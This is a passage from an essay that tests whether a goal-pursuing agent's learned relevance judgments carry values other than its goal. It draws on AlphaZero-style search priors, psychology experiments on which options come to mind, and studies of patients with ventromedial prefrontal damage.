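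A lasting prior still affects the choice however long the agent searches. If B's prior were exactly zero, the second half of its score would stay at zero and the program would never try it. AlphaZero excludes illegal moves this way, which does no harm, but other programs exclude legal ones. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) describes an AlphaZero-style program that designs chemical processes. At the start of each search, it draws at most 16 candidate actions at random, weighted by the prior, then repeatedly discards the worse half. Over four rounds, each remaining candidate gets 3, 6, 12 and then 28 simulations, for a total of 200 across all candidates. With a thousand times as many simulations, the program would evaluate the same 16 actions more thoroughly but still consider no others, although the next search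 might draw different ones.

Programmers have good reasons to accept this limit. *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same method to the design of quantum circuits, and explains that the method excels when the possible actions far outnumber the simulations the program can run. The program could not try every action in that case anyway.

A prior's influence can also fade too slowly for the fading to matter in practice. If B had a prior of one in a million, the rule above would first try it after about 110 billion simulations. At 60,000 simulations a second, roughly AlphaZero's speed in chess, that would take three weeks for a single move.

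Training gives AlphaZero a second way to correct a bad prior. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that each training search used only 800 simulations, too few to reach B in the example. But the program also added random noise to the priors at the root. If the noise raised B from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowered A to match, the search would try B after about 80 simulations and give it more than 80% of the 800. The program then adjusts its network to predict the results of its searches, so B starts with a higher prior the next time a similar position comes up.

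### How strong the prior is, and what search adds

A good prior can play well on its own. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the network from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, by having it play the move it rated most probable, without looking ahead. Its Elo rating was 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that had beaten the European champion two years earlier. With search, the full program reached 5,185. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

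Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, testing AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

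Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. The middle column shows the results of using only the value network, where the program scores the position after every legal move and picks the best. This method needs no option prior, yet it beat the policy network in both cases. A chess position has few enough legal moves that a program can easily consider them all one step deep. The prior becomes important further down the tree, where the possibilities multiply.

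The prior also let AlphaZero search far less than its rivals. In *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues matched it against Stockfish, then a conventional engine with hand-built chess knowledge. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. It lost with a thirtieth of the time, as chess24 reported, so even with this prior AlphaZero needed a fair amount of search.

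Policy networks have become much stronger since those matches, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Stockfish now evaluates positions with its own neural network and has retaken the lead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Researchers are still working on how best to combine a prior with the values a search finds, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares several methods at different search budgets in chess and small-board Go.

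### Whether the agent has to learn its priors

Taken strictly, the second premise of the argument from relevance, that a capable agent needs learned relevance judgments, is false. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with judgments that came mostly from people. Silver and colleagues describe how the 2016 version of Stockfish, which had a similar design, scored a position by adding up weighted features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. Programmers had set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Other hand-written rules determined which moves the program examined first and which it examined less deeply.

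One of these techniques, alpha-beta pruning, ignores moves without risk of missing a better result. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw, and then sees that a different move lets Black win at once. White can drop that move without checking Black's remaining replies. The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. In the eight-move search above, the best order would cut 656 billion positions to about 1.6 million, and the worst would save nothing. The program arrives at the same evaluation either way, so a rule for ordering moves can greatly speed up the search without introducing any values into the result. Stockfish's other shortcuts were less safe. One relied on the assumption that some move is always better than passing, which is false in certain endgames.

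In small domains, a program can do without relevance judgments. Programmers have worked backwards from the final positions of chess games to build tables that list the best move in every position with six pieces or fewer, and in some with seven. They did not need a way to select which of these positions were worth considering.

In theory, exhaustive methods extend to large problems too. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a universal search that runs every possible program at once and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If some program can solve the problem, and a solution is easy to check, Levin's method takes at most a constant multiple of that program's time. But for a program of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, the constant is around 2^1000, or 10^301. The method also needs a way to check its answers, which is possible for a password but not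 for a business plan that takes ten years to pay off. Its preference for short programs is also an option prior, though one that is not learned and is unrelated to the goal.

Computing power and priors can partly replace each other in programs that fall between a lookup table and a perfect instinct. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's policy network without search came within 180 rating points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Much of the computing is done in advance, during training. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, with 800 simulations for every move. Ruoss and colleagues trained their own network on 15 billion evaluations that would have taken a single Stockfish process 8,864 days to produce. The network then reached grandmaster level against people online without searching.

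So a capable agent in a large domain needs strong relevance judgments, but it doesn't have to learn them. This weakens the argument only slightly, because its proponents mostly care about agents in the open world, where hand-written rules have worked poorly.

### Learned relevance in the service of one goal

AlphaZero satisfies the first two premises. It can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, and it relies on learned judgments to choose which ones. Yet its only training signal was the result of each game, scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value network learned to predict that result, the searches used its predictions, and the policy network learned to imitate the searches. Given the rules of the game, AlphaZero's judgments about which moves to consider therefore come entirely from the goal of winning.

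Heylighen argued that any agent that searches step by step needs a value system for judging the steps as well as the outcome. AlphaZero's value system consists only of a forecast of the outcome. Even the older Stockfish, which took king safety into account, a value under Heylighen's broad definition, combined all its criteria into one number. According to Heylighen, nothing in animals combines all their values into one number.

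AlphaZero's games suggest that the useful habits it learned in training did not become preferences of their own. Silver and colleagues report that it several times sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it sometimes moved its king to the middle of the board, which DeepMind (2018) describes as contrary to shogi theory. A player with an independent attachment to its pieces or to a sheltered king would presumably have been more reluctant to make such moves. Playing style can't rule out every small bias, and the two-move example shows that a prior can change which move is chosen when the search is short. In that example, though, the prior's influence fades as the search continues, so more search removes the bias.

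The first two premises therefore do not lead to the conclusion by themselves. An agent can rely heavily on learned judgments of relevance and still have nothing that competes with its one goal. Anyone who accepts the argument has to show why other agents' relevance judgments would be different.

### Beyond fixed moves and a clear score

The difference may lie in the game itself, since a board game has a fixed list of moves and one clear score, and most of life has neither. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Axios that it wasn't clear how far the method would generalize, because Go has defined rules, unlike a busy street full of unpredictable pedestrians. Jaeger, Vervaeke and colleagues would say that AlphaZero operates in a small world that someone else defined. This reply combines claims about the rules, the moves and the score, and they don't all hold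 equally well.

Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned its own model of how moves change the situation instead of being given the rules. It matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and set records on a collection of 57 Atari video games. But in the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest this was because MuZero's model was less accurate for those games. If so, more search would not always make priors matter less, because search corrects a prior only if it can tell good options from bad ones. An agent with a poor model of the world might search for a very long time and still choose roughly what its prior favored.

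The fixed list of moves matters more. AlphaZero's network gives a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable chess moves, so the search can eventually try even a very strange legal move. Nobody can write such a list for a paperclip company. An agent has to generate its own options, perhaps with the help of a language model, and further search can't raise the score of a plan it never generates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a variant called Sampled MuZero that handles very large or continuous sets of actions by planning over a sample of them. This keeps planning feasible but makes each search depend on which actions are sampled. We should therefore expect priors in open-ended settings to last longer and exclude more. This strengthens the case that relevance judgments limit what an agent finds, but it doesn't give the agent a second goal. A program that plans over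 16 candidate actions can still choose among them by a single measure.

The most important difference is that games have a clear score. AlphaZero could learn relevance from winning alone because it could play 44 million games and see the result of each. Nobody can run that many paperclip companies to learn what is worth attending to, so a designer will probably take relevance judgments from another source, most likely records of what people have said and done. That would make the third premise much more plausible, since the judgments would come from something other than the agent's goal.

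Judgments learned from humans can still serve a single goal. The original AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, whose play presumably reflected fashion, caution and taste as well as the wish to win. DeepMind used that network to suggest moves for the search. It also trained a copy of the network further to win games, then used the copy's games against itself to train a value network to predict the winner. AlphaGo therefore first considered moves a human expert might play, but evaluated them by the chance of winning. For comparison with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, Silver and colleagues trained a network purely on human games. That network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. So an agent may not need judgments learned from humans when feedback about the goal is plentiful.

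Go experts were trying to win, so their habits already suited AlphaGo's goal. Human writing in general comes from people with many different goals, so a prior learned from it may suit any one goal much less well. An agent may also have much less feedback with which to correct that prior.

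## Which options come to people's minds

People learn what is worth attending to while pursuing many goals, so their relevance judgments are a good place to look for values that don't come from the goal at hand. Psychologists have studied these judgments by giving people a problem and recording every option they think of and the one they pick. The results support the third premise of the argument from relevance fairly well, but they support the fourth much less, because the values that shape what people think of often have no visible effect on what they choose.

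Most experiments on decision-making skip the stage at which options arise, because the experimenter supplies them. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, pointed out that in everyday life people usually have to think of their own options. Someone who misses a train has to come up with ways to fill the time, and can't choose one that never comes to mind. Sometimes people don't even have an explicit goal. A person with an unexpectedly free day might notice the film listings and think of going to the cinema, but probably not if they dislike films. Someone who values company is likely to think of calling a friend, and someone who values achievement may think of working on a manuscript. Kalis and colleagues suggested that unstated goals and motives guide what people think of, though there were few experiments on this at the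 time.

### The likely and the good

Chess was a convenient place to begin because analysts can judge the strength of each move. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that world-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but reached the promising ones much sooner. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) later studied the moves that players think of in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*. *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems* (Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips, 2022) summarizes that study's finding that the first move that comes to an expert's mind is often the best one. Experts seem to have something like AlphaZero's policy network. But their habits come mostly from trying to win at chess, so we can't learn much from them about values that come from other sources.

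In *What Comes to Mind*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) studied 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. They asked 100 people to estimate either the average or the ideal amount, and another 100 to give the first number that came to mind. The typical first number lay between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 quantities, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The average influenced the first number far more than the ideal did, with a weight of 0.77 against 0.18.

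In a second experiment, Bear and colleagues invented a hobby called "flubbing" to control what people knew about it. The 400 participants each saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants learned that flubbing was good for them, and others that too much was dangerous. The researchers then asked, without warning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers averaged 60 minutes when flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was harmful. Estimates of the average amount differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes.

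The formula that best fitted these answers multiplied how common an amount was by how good it was. If flubbing is healthy, and 35 and 75 minutes are equally common, then 75 minutes is about ten times as good under the fitted formula and should come to mind far more often. The product is low for an amount that is excellent but very rare, or common but terrible. Bear and colleagues also tested whether any extra information would have the same effect, by telling some people about the altitude at which others flubbed. Information about altitude changed the answers less than information about health did.

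People can distinguish what is likely from what is good when they make predictions. In *The development of the "first thing that comes to mind"*, Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz (2025) told adults either that a fictional tool worked better if it was longer or that it worked better if it was shorter. The first tool that came to mind tended towards the better length, but predictions of a randomly chosen tool's length did not.

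Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed work from across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. They proposed that this bias exists mainly to help people make decisions. However, an action that is generally valuable can still be useless in a particular situation.

### Stored value and present value

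A cook may have usually enjoyed steak, but it would be a bad dinner tonight because the guest is a vegetarian. The cached value of steak is a stored estimate of how good it has generally been, and it doesn't depend on who the guest is. Its context-specific value is an estimate of how good it would be tonight, which the cook works out from the likely results of serving it. Looking up a cached value is quicker and easier than working out a context-specific one, but less accurate.

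In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) proposed that people use cached values to generate a set of options to consider and context-specific values to choose from it. They tested the idea with a simulation and nine experiments on 3,972 people in the United States.

In the main simulation, an agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up cached values takes no time, working out one context-specific value takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action will find the best one but has time to perform it only once, while an agent that relies only on cached values can act 41 times, though often unsuitably. The table shows one case, where the correlation between cached and context-specific values is 0.5. Values are in standard deviations above the average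 action, and all figures are rounded.

| What the agent evaluates before each choice | Actions it has time for | Value per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (acts on cached value) | 41 | 1.6 | 66 |
| The 5 actions with the highest cached values | 34 | 2.4 | 83 |
| 5 actions at random | 34 | 1.2 | 40 |
| All 1,000 actions | 1 | 3.2 | 3 |

Morris and colleagues found that the best consideration set held between 2 and 12 actions at every correlation below 1 that they tried between the two kinds of value. Habit alone was best when the two matched perfectly. Evaluating every action came close to the best result only when there were few actions and each took a long time to perform. The simulated agents all maximized a single reward, so an agent with one goal also has good reason to use cached values to fill its consideration set.

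The researchers then looked for this pattern in people. In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid foods that were moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook. Afterwards they listed every food they had thought of, including those they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each in general and how well it suited that night. In the 185 responses analysed, general liking predicted what came to mind much better than suitability did, with standardized effects of 0.47 and 0.16.

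The final choice followed suitability instead. Of the foods people chose, 85% were above the middle of the suitability scale and 3% were below it. General liking had no clear effect and, if anything, made people slightly less likely to choose a food.

In a second version, Morris and colleagues asked people to cook for a friend on crutches, who had similar restrictions, and told them they would not eat any of the food themselves. People's own tastes still predicted what they thought of, with an effect of 0.57, compared with 0.17 for what suited the friend. Suitability again predicted the choice. In a third version, the researchers tested whether people were just thinking of the foods they ate most often. Frequency had an effect of 0.12, but liking had a larger one of 0.34.

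Foods differ in many ways besides how much people like them, so the researchers also created cached values from scratch. Participants spent 132 rounds choosing between pairs of months, each worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and the researchers stressed that the old points were irrelevant. Months that had been worth more points were still more likely to come to mind. The effect was small. Based on the trend in the first of these experiments, a 12-point month had about 40% better odds of coming to mind than a 1-point month. The old points had no detectable effect on which month people chose among those they had thought of.

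Morris and colleagues also asked some people which dinner they would most want someone to cook for them, and others which they would least want. Liked foods came to mind during the search for a bad dinner over six times as often as disliked foods did during the search for a good one. People apparently can't reverse their search for good dinners the way a car buyer can switch from looking for cars below $20,000 to looking for cars above it. A similar experiment with months gave weaker evidence, because only one of its two rounds of data showed a significant effect.

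### Values from outside the task

The dinner for a friend illustrates the third premise. The cook wants to please the friend, but the cook's own tastes largely determine which dishes the cook considers. Those tastes come from years of meals that had nothing to do with this friend, and they persist even when they don't help with the present goal.

In the experiments with months, participants could earn a bonus in both parts, so the old points did not represent a second goal that competed with the first. Participants had learned a habit of attention while trying to earn money, and they kept it even when it no longer earned them any. A filter learned in pursuit of a goal can therefore interfere with that goal later.

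People even seem to understand that the options someone thinks of can reveal what they value. *Inverse option generation* describes four studies of how people make this inference. Suppose a friend is planning dinner for a vegetarian couple, mentions pizza, burritos and penne alfredo, and then settles on a stir-fry. Pizza and burritos are common enough to occur to anyone, but mentioning penne suggests that the friend especially likes it. That fondness would have affected which dishes the friend considered, even though they chose something else.

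The stir-fry also illustrates the difficulty for the fourth premise. Cached values constrained the goal mainly in one of the three ways, by affecting which options people found. An agent of this kind could think of several irrelevant plans, reject them all, and still choose whatever best served its one goal. For the months, the combined data favoured, by a factor of about 300, the view that old points had no effect on the final choice. The dinner experiments are less conclusive, because in two of them a statistical comparison gave some support to including general liking as an influence on choice.

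### Immoral acts and what seems possible

For the paperclip maximizer, the important question is whether a human-like filter would leave out harmful plans. Phillips and Cushman (2017) studied a similar question in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*. They described situations, such as a man's car breaking down on the way to the airport, and asked participants whether he could take particular actions. Some participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, according to Inside Science, while others had time to think. Both groups generally said that the man could hail a taxi but could not teleport. The two groups disagreed about acts such as sneaking onto public transport.

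In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips reports that people in a hurry judged immoral and irrational solutions impossible almost 40% of the time, while people who reflected first rarely did. Young children may even say that an immoral act would require magic.

Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that people answer this way because they want to be practical rather than scientifically accurate. They shouldn't do immoral or irrational things anyway, so treating them as impossible saves time. Phillips likewise argues in TheScienceBreaker that the mistake is often useful, because immoral and irrational acts are seldom good solutions to people's problems.

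Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, found the effect again in a registered report, a type of study whose plan reviewers approve before seeing any results. The effect varied with how immoral the act was. The researchers also expected it to change in wartime, when the rules allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants but not civilians. But the war setting did not alter people's quick judgments in the way they had predicted, perhaps because these judgments reflect what is usually wrong and adjust poorly to special circumstances, much as cached values do.

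This is the best evidence that ordinary human relevance judgments have moral content, but it is limited. Participants judged options that the researchers had written for someone else, so the experiments did not measure which options people would think of for themselves. Even people in a hurry accepted most of the immoral options as possible. The same default also covered irrational acts, so it may track what tends to turn out badly rather than morality in particular.

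Time for reflection also removed most of the effect, which suggests a prior whose influence shrinks as the search goes on. An agent that plans for an hour would have time to get past a reaction that people overcome in seconds. But Phillips and Cushman found that some more considered judgments, such as whether circumstances forced a person to act, still depend on the quick sense of what was possible. Someone may know on reflection that an immoral way out existed and still judge the situation as if it hadn't.

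### Good plans with low stored values

A low cached value can also keep a plan from coming to mind even when it would serve the goal very well. Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) designed puzzles to study this problem in *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*. Players moved around a grid representing a train yard. They earned points by pushing cargo onto targets and lost points if the train hit something. Each piece of cargo counted for either one or two points. Players first practised on 60 grids, where switching the train away from cargo was often worthwhile but pushing cargo in front of the train never was.

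The test included two new kinds of problem. In the switching problems, the best move was to divert the train away from valuable cargo and into cheap cargo. In the pushing problems, the best move was to shove cheap cargo into the train's path to protect the valuable cargo. The loss was the same either way, but players solved 94.5% of the switching problems and only 62.5% of the pushing problems. The puzzles resemble the trolley problem, in which philosophers ask whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. Zhang and colleagues used cargo instead of people, and saw no reason to think that players had moral objections to losing it.

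Players probably didn't think of the push, because its advantage would have been obvious if they had. After solving one pushing problem, they became about 13% more likely to solve later ones. In a second experiment, players solved 37% of the pushing problems when they had seven seconds to finish, and 60% when they had to wait seven seconds before starting. The extra time helped less with switching problems, where success rose from 84% to 96%. Mere reluctance to sacrifice cargo wouldn't explain why the extra time helped so much.

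The researchers then gave the same puzzles to a program built broadly like AlphaZero, with a search guided by a neural network trained on practice problems. The program also did badly on pushing problems, because its network rated the push too low, so the search seldom tried it. The gap narrowed as the search ran more simulations. When the researchers removed the network's estimates, the program no longer had special trouble with pushing.

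This result weakens one argument for the third premise. The program's only goal was to score points, and it learned all its move values from scoring points, but those values kept it from finding the best plan. An agent's failure to consider an option is therefore not evidence that the agent cares about anything besides its goal.

The human players differed from the program in a way that favours the premise. In a further experiment under time pressure, people who had skipped the practice solved only 16% of the pushing problems and people who had practised solved 17%, so practice can't have been the main source of their difficulty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people had already met many situations in which it makes sense to avoid a collision and few in which it makes sense to cause one. If so, they brought a relevance judgment into the game from earlier experience.

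### How firmly the filter holds

People can get past these filters by continuing to think. Srinivasan and colleagues gave 477 participants open-ended problems, such as how to get an expensive medicine for a sick partner when insurance won't cover it. Each participant wrote down six or eight options in turn. First ideas tended to get higher ratings than later ones, and they varied less from person to person. But even first ideas could be drastic. One participant, asked how to help a friend whose arm was stuck in a crevice on a hiking trip, began with "cut her arm off".

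People add options to their consideration set slowly, even when given more time. In a pilot study, Morris and colleagues gave 599 people between 5 and 25 seconds to choose a dinner. On average, people reported thinking of 3.7 foods, and an extra 20 seconds added fewer than one. A suggestion from someone else can add an option much faster. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chess novice who would never think of sacrificing a valuable piece, but who can see why the move wins once someone suggests it. An agent that works with other people, or reads what they write, will often get such suggestions.

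The measurements have weaknesses. Participants usually reported their thoughts after making a decision, and they may have forgotten options they dismissed immediately. Morris and colleagues accepted this risk because asking people to think aloud might have changed how they decided. Nobody knows all the foods each person could have thought of. If people know more foods they like than dislike, even random recall would produce mostly liked ones. The experiments with months avoid this problem because there are only twelve, but their effects were much smaller. When the months lost points instead of earning them, cached value had no detectable effect on what came to mind.

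Value may not be the main factor. Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind*, note that someone trying to think of crimes will probably think of murder before jaywalking, although jaywalking is much less bad. They asked 123 people to list members of familiar categories, including zoo animals, jobs and vegetables. Some of the features that predicted which items came to mind had little to do with being good, such as how dangerous a zoo animal is. The features that best predicted what came to mind also tended to be the easiest for people to use when asked to list examples, with a correlation of 0.61.

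Mills and Phillips propose that people search for options by whichever features have been most useful to know about in the past. On this account, good dinners come to mind because quality matters most in a dinner, while danger matters more in a tiger. That would make relevance judgments broader than values, so an agent could inherit a human sense of what is important about tigers without inheriting any wish to avoid them.

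A more basic doubt is that a cached value may be only a quick estimate of what will serve a person next time. The cached value of steak summarizes how well steak has served the person who ate it, and it can be wrong tonight even if the person wants only a good dinner. The simulated agents used cached values this way, as a quick guide to a single reward.

People's estimates differ from those of the simulated agents because they combine several goals. A person develops a sense of what makes a good dinner while caring about taste, health, cost and company. If an agent with one goal borrowed that sense, as a language model might from human writing, its first ideas would tend towards what generally suits people. This tendency might disappear if the agent searched for longer or noticed that it was hindering its goal. In that case, the tendency would be a shortcut rather than an additional goal.

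## What brain damage shows about options and goals

Healthy people can't switch off their learned sense of what is worth considering, so it is hard to see how they would plan without it. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps people value their options, offers a rough test. If a capable agent needs many values in order to plan, patients who lose part of their ability to value things should struggle to pursue any goal. Many do struggle in daily life, but in some experiments they pursued the goal as well as healthy people, and one patient did much better.

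### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

The best-known patient is a man whom researchers call EVR, and whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio later described under the name Elliot. Schneider and Koenigs summarize his history in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. He was prudent and responsible until age 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged both sides of his vmPFC. He then became too unreliable and disorganized to keep a job. He went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture, his long marriage ended, and he eventually moved in with his parents. Yet he did at least as well as healthy people on almost every standard test of intelligence, language and attention.

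He also struggled with small decisions. Paul Eslinger and Damasio reported in 1985 that he could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing the restaurants' menus, seating plans and management. He would drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still not choose. He was a little like Dennett's robot R2D1, which is still listing things to ignore when the bomb goes off.

Damasio's explanation was the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When something turns out badly, a person has an emotional reaction, including bodily changes such as a tight stomach. The vmPFC links that reaction to the kind of situation that caused it. Later, when the person considers a similar option, the vmPFC brings back the reaction or a trace of it, and the bad feeling marks the option as one to avoid. The person can then drop it without working through all its consequences. Without these markers,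 Elliot had to reason about every restaurant at length and had no signal for when to stop.

If Damasio was right, people rely on learned relevance judgments even to choose a restaurant, as we would expect from the second premise of the argument from relevance. His hypothesis also gives some support to the third premise, because the markers come from a lifetime of pleasures and pains unrelated to the present task.

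But Elliot is a poor model of a single-minded agent, which can judge plans by its one goal. On Damasio's account, Elliot had lost part of his ability to evaluate anything, including plans for goals he sincerely wanted to reach. We can't tell from his case how someone would manage with one strong concern and a working ability to judge what served it.

### The gambling task

Much of the experimental support for somatic markers comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people repeatedly take cards from four decks. In the original version, ten cards from a bad deck paid $1,000 but carried $1,250 in penalties, while ten from a good deck paid $500 and carried $250. Healthy people gradually moved to the good decks. They also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one, which researchers measured as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. *Impaired social response reversal*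 (2000) describes these responses as warning somatic markers. Patients with vmPFC damage kept taking cards from the bad decks and did not show the warning response.

Critics have offered simpler explanations. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely in 2004 and found that by the time people chose well, they could usually say which decks were better, so they wouldn't need a bodily hunch. The order of the cards also matters. The bad decks start with large payments and the penalties come later, so players have to unlearn an early preference, and patients with vmPFC damage often struggle to change their behaviour when rewards change. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the penalties came early, the patients did about as well as healthy people.

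Damage to other frontal areas can also impair performance on the task. Schneider and Koenigs still think the vmPFC has a special role, partly because a study of 344 people with brain damage linked poor performance most strongly to that region. They also point out that the somatic marker hypothesis doesn't explain why patients do badly on some memory tests that involve neither emotion nor choice, or why they often feel more anger and frustration than before their injury but less guilt and embarrassment.

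The gambling task is therefore much better evidence that the vmPFC helps people learn from changing rewards than that gut feelings narrow their options. It could hardly test whether feelings narrow options, because participants are given all four decks to choose from at the start.

### Thinking of options and noticing what matters

In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave Elliot a series of hypothetical social problems, such as how someone might keep a spouse from getting angry about a broken flowerpot. He produced as many relevant solutions as healthy people and foresaw the consequences just as well. The tests did not require him to choose a solution and live with the results, however, and Damasio later recalled that at the end of one session Elliot remarked that after all this he still wouldn't know what to do.

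On this evidence, the damage affected how Elliot chose but not which options he considered. But later work suggests that he was unusual. In 2017, Peters, Fellows and Sheldon gave a group of patients open-ended problems, such as dealing with an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. Schneider and Koenigs report that the patients thought of fewer valid solutions than the comparison groups. In an earlier study, patients with frontal damage had trouble coming up with a workable plan for saving money. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* also casts doubt on whether such patients keep all their social knowledge.

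The group results are a better guide to what usually happens, since Elliot was a single patient with exceptionally good test scores. But his case shows that a person can still list sensible options and yet make ruinous decisions, so thinking of options and choosing one must depend on at least partly separate abilities.

Some patients have difficulty judging what is relevant. Schneider and Koenigs describe an experiment with vmPFC patients who had a history of confabulation (producing false memories without intending to deceive). The patients first judged which words were relevant to going to bed, then judged the same words for a visit to the doctor. They counted bedtime words as relevant to the doctor's visit more often than other people did. Their sense of what was relevant stayed fixed on the previous situation.

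*Disentangling the component processes in complex planning impairments following ventromedial prefrontal lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) used a board game to find out which parts of planning fail. In Four-in-a-Row, two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to examine. Ten patients with vmPFC damage, eight with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people each played 40 games against a computer.

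The researchers then fitted a planning program to each person's moves. It scores a position by features such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square open, explores the most promising moves first, and discards moves that look much worse than the best one. The researchers used the settings that best matched each player to estimate how far ahead the player looked, how well they weighed the features, and how often they missed one.

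| Patients with vmPFC damage | Compared with other brain-damaged patients | Compared with healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | weaker | weaker |
| Features overlooked | more | more |
| Moves planned ahead | fewer | no clear difference |
| Weighing of features | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The typical vmPFC patient was about 100 rating points weaker than the typical player in either of the other groups. The clearest reason was that the patients overlooked things on the board, such as a chance to win or a threat they needed to block. There was less evidence that they misjudged the value of what they did notice.

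This is good evidence that even an agent with one clear goal needs to notice what is relevant to that goal. It does not support the third premise, because everything the patients missed was relevant to winning, and a player who cared only about Four-in-a-Row would need the same ability.

Holton and colleagues also gave a larger group a simpler task with two choices in a row and found no differences between patients and healthy people. None of the groups showed clear signs of planning ahead in that task, so the result doesn't show that vmPFC damage spares simple planning.

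### Keeping to the relevant options

Once several options are in view, a person still has to keep the irrelevant ones from interfering. Someone choosing between fish and pasta should make the same choice whether or not the menu also has a steak they won't order. Noonan, Chau and colleagues tested this in *Contrasting Effects of Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Lesions on Credit Assignment*, using a game in which people chose among three options that paid off with different probabilities. Patients with vmPFC damage chose more randomly than healthy people when there was a valuable alternative to distract them. Patients with damage further to the side did not have this problem, but were worse at working out which choices had earned a reward.

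The vmPFC therefore seems to help confine a decision to the options that matter. Such a filter helps someone pursue any goal more consistently, so it would also benefit an agent with a single goal.

Patients can also fail to act on what they currently want. Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, taught people to press one key for a sweet food and another for a savoury one, which they initially liked equally. They then gave the participants a bowlful of one food and told them to eat as much as they could. In the final round, participants could press either key, knowing that they would have to eat whatever they collected. Healthy people pressed less often for the food they had just filled up on. The six patients with vmPFC damage pressed for it as often as before, although they, like the healthy people, now rated it as less desirable.

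Healthy people planning a dinner chose mostly by context-specific value, but these patients behaved as if the cached value of a key press determined their choice. They knew they no longer wanted the food, but this did not change what they did.

Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, suggest another explanation. The machines kept delivering food during the final round, so healthy people may have learned then that one key now produced something unpleasant. The patients might have been slow to adjust to any change. A cleaner test would withhold the food until the end, so that participants had to rely on what they had already learned about each key. On either explanation, damage to a region involved in valuing things made these patients worse at pursuing their current goal.

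### Attention that keeps people on a goal

In the experiments described so far, losing part of the filter made people less effective, but a fishing experiment had a different result. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, asked people to fill as many nets as they could in a fixed number of turns. On each turn, participants saw how much crab, octopus and fish was on offer and picked one to add to the net. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so anyone who switched had to throw away its contents.

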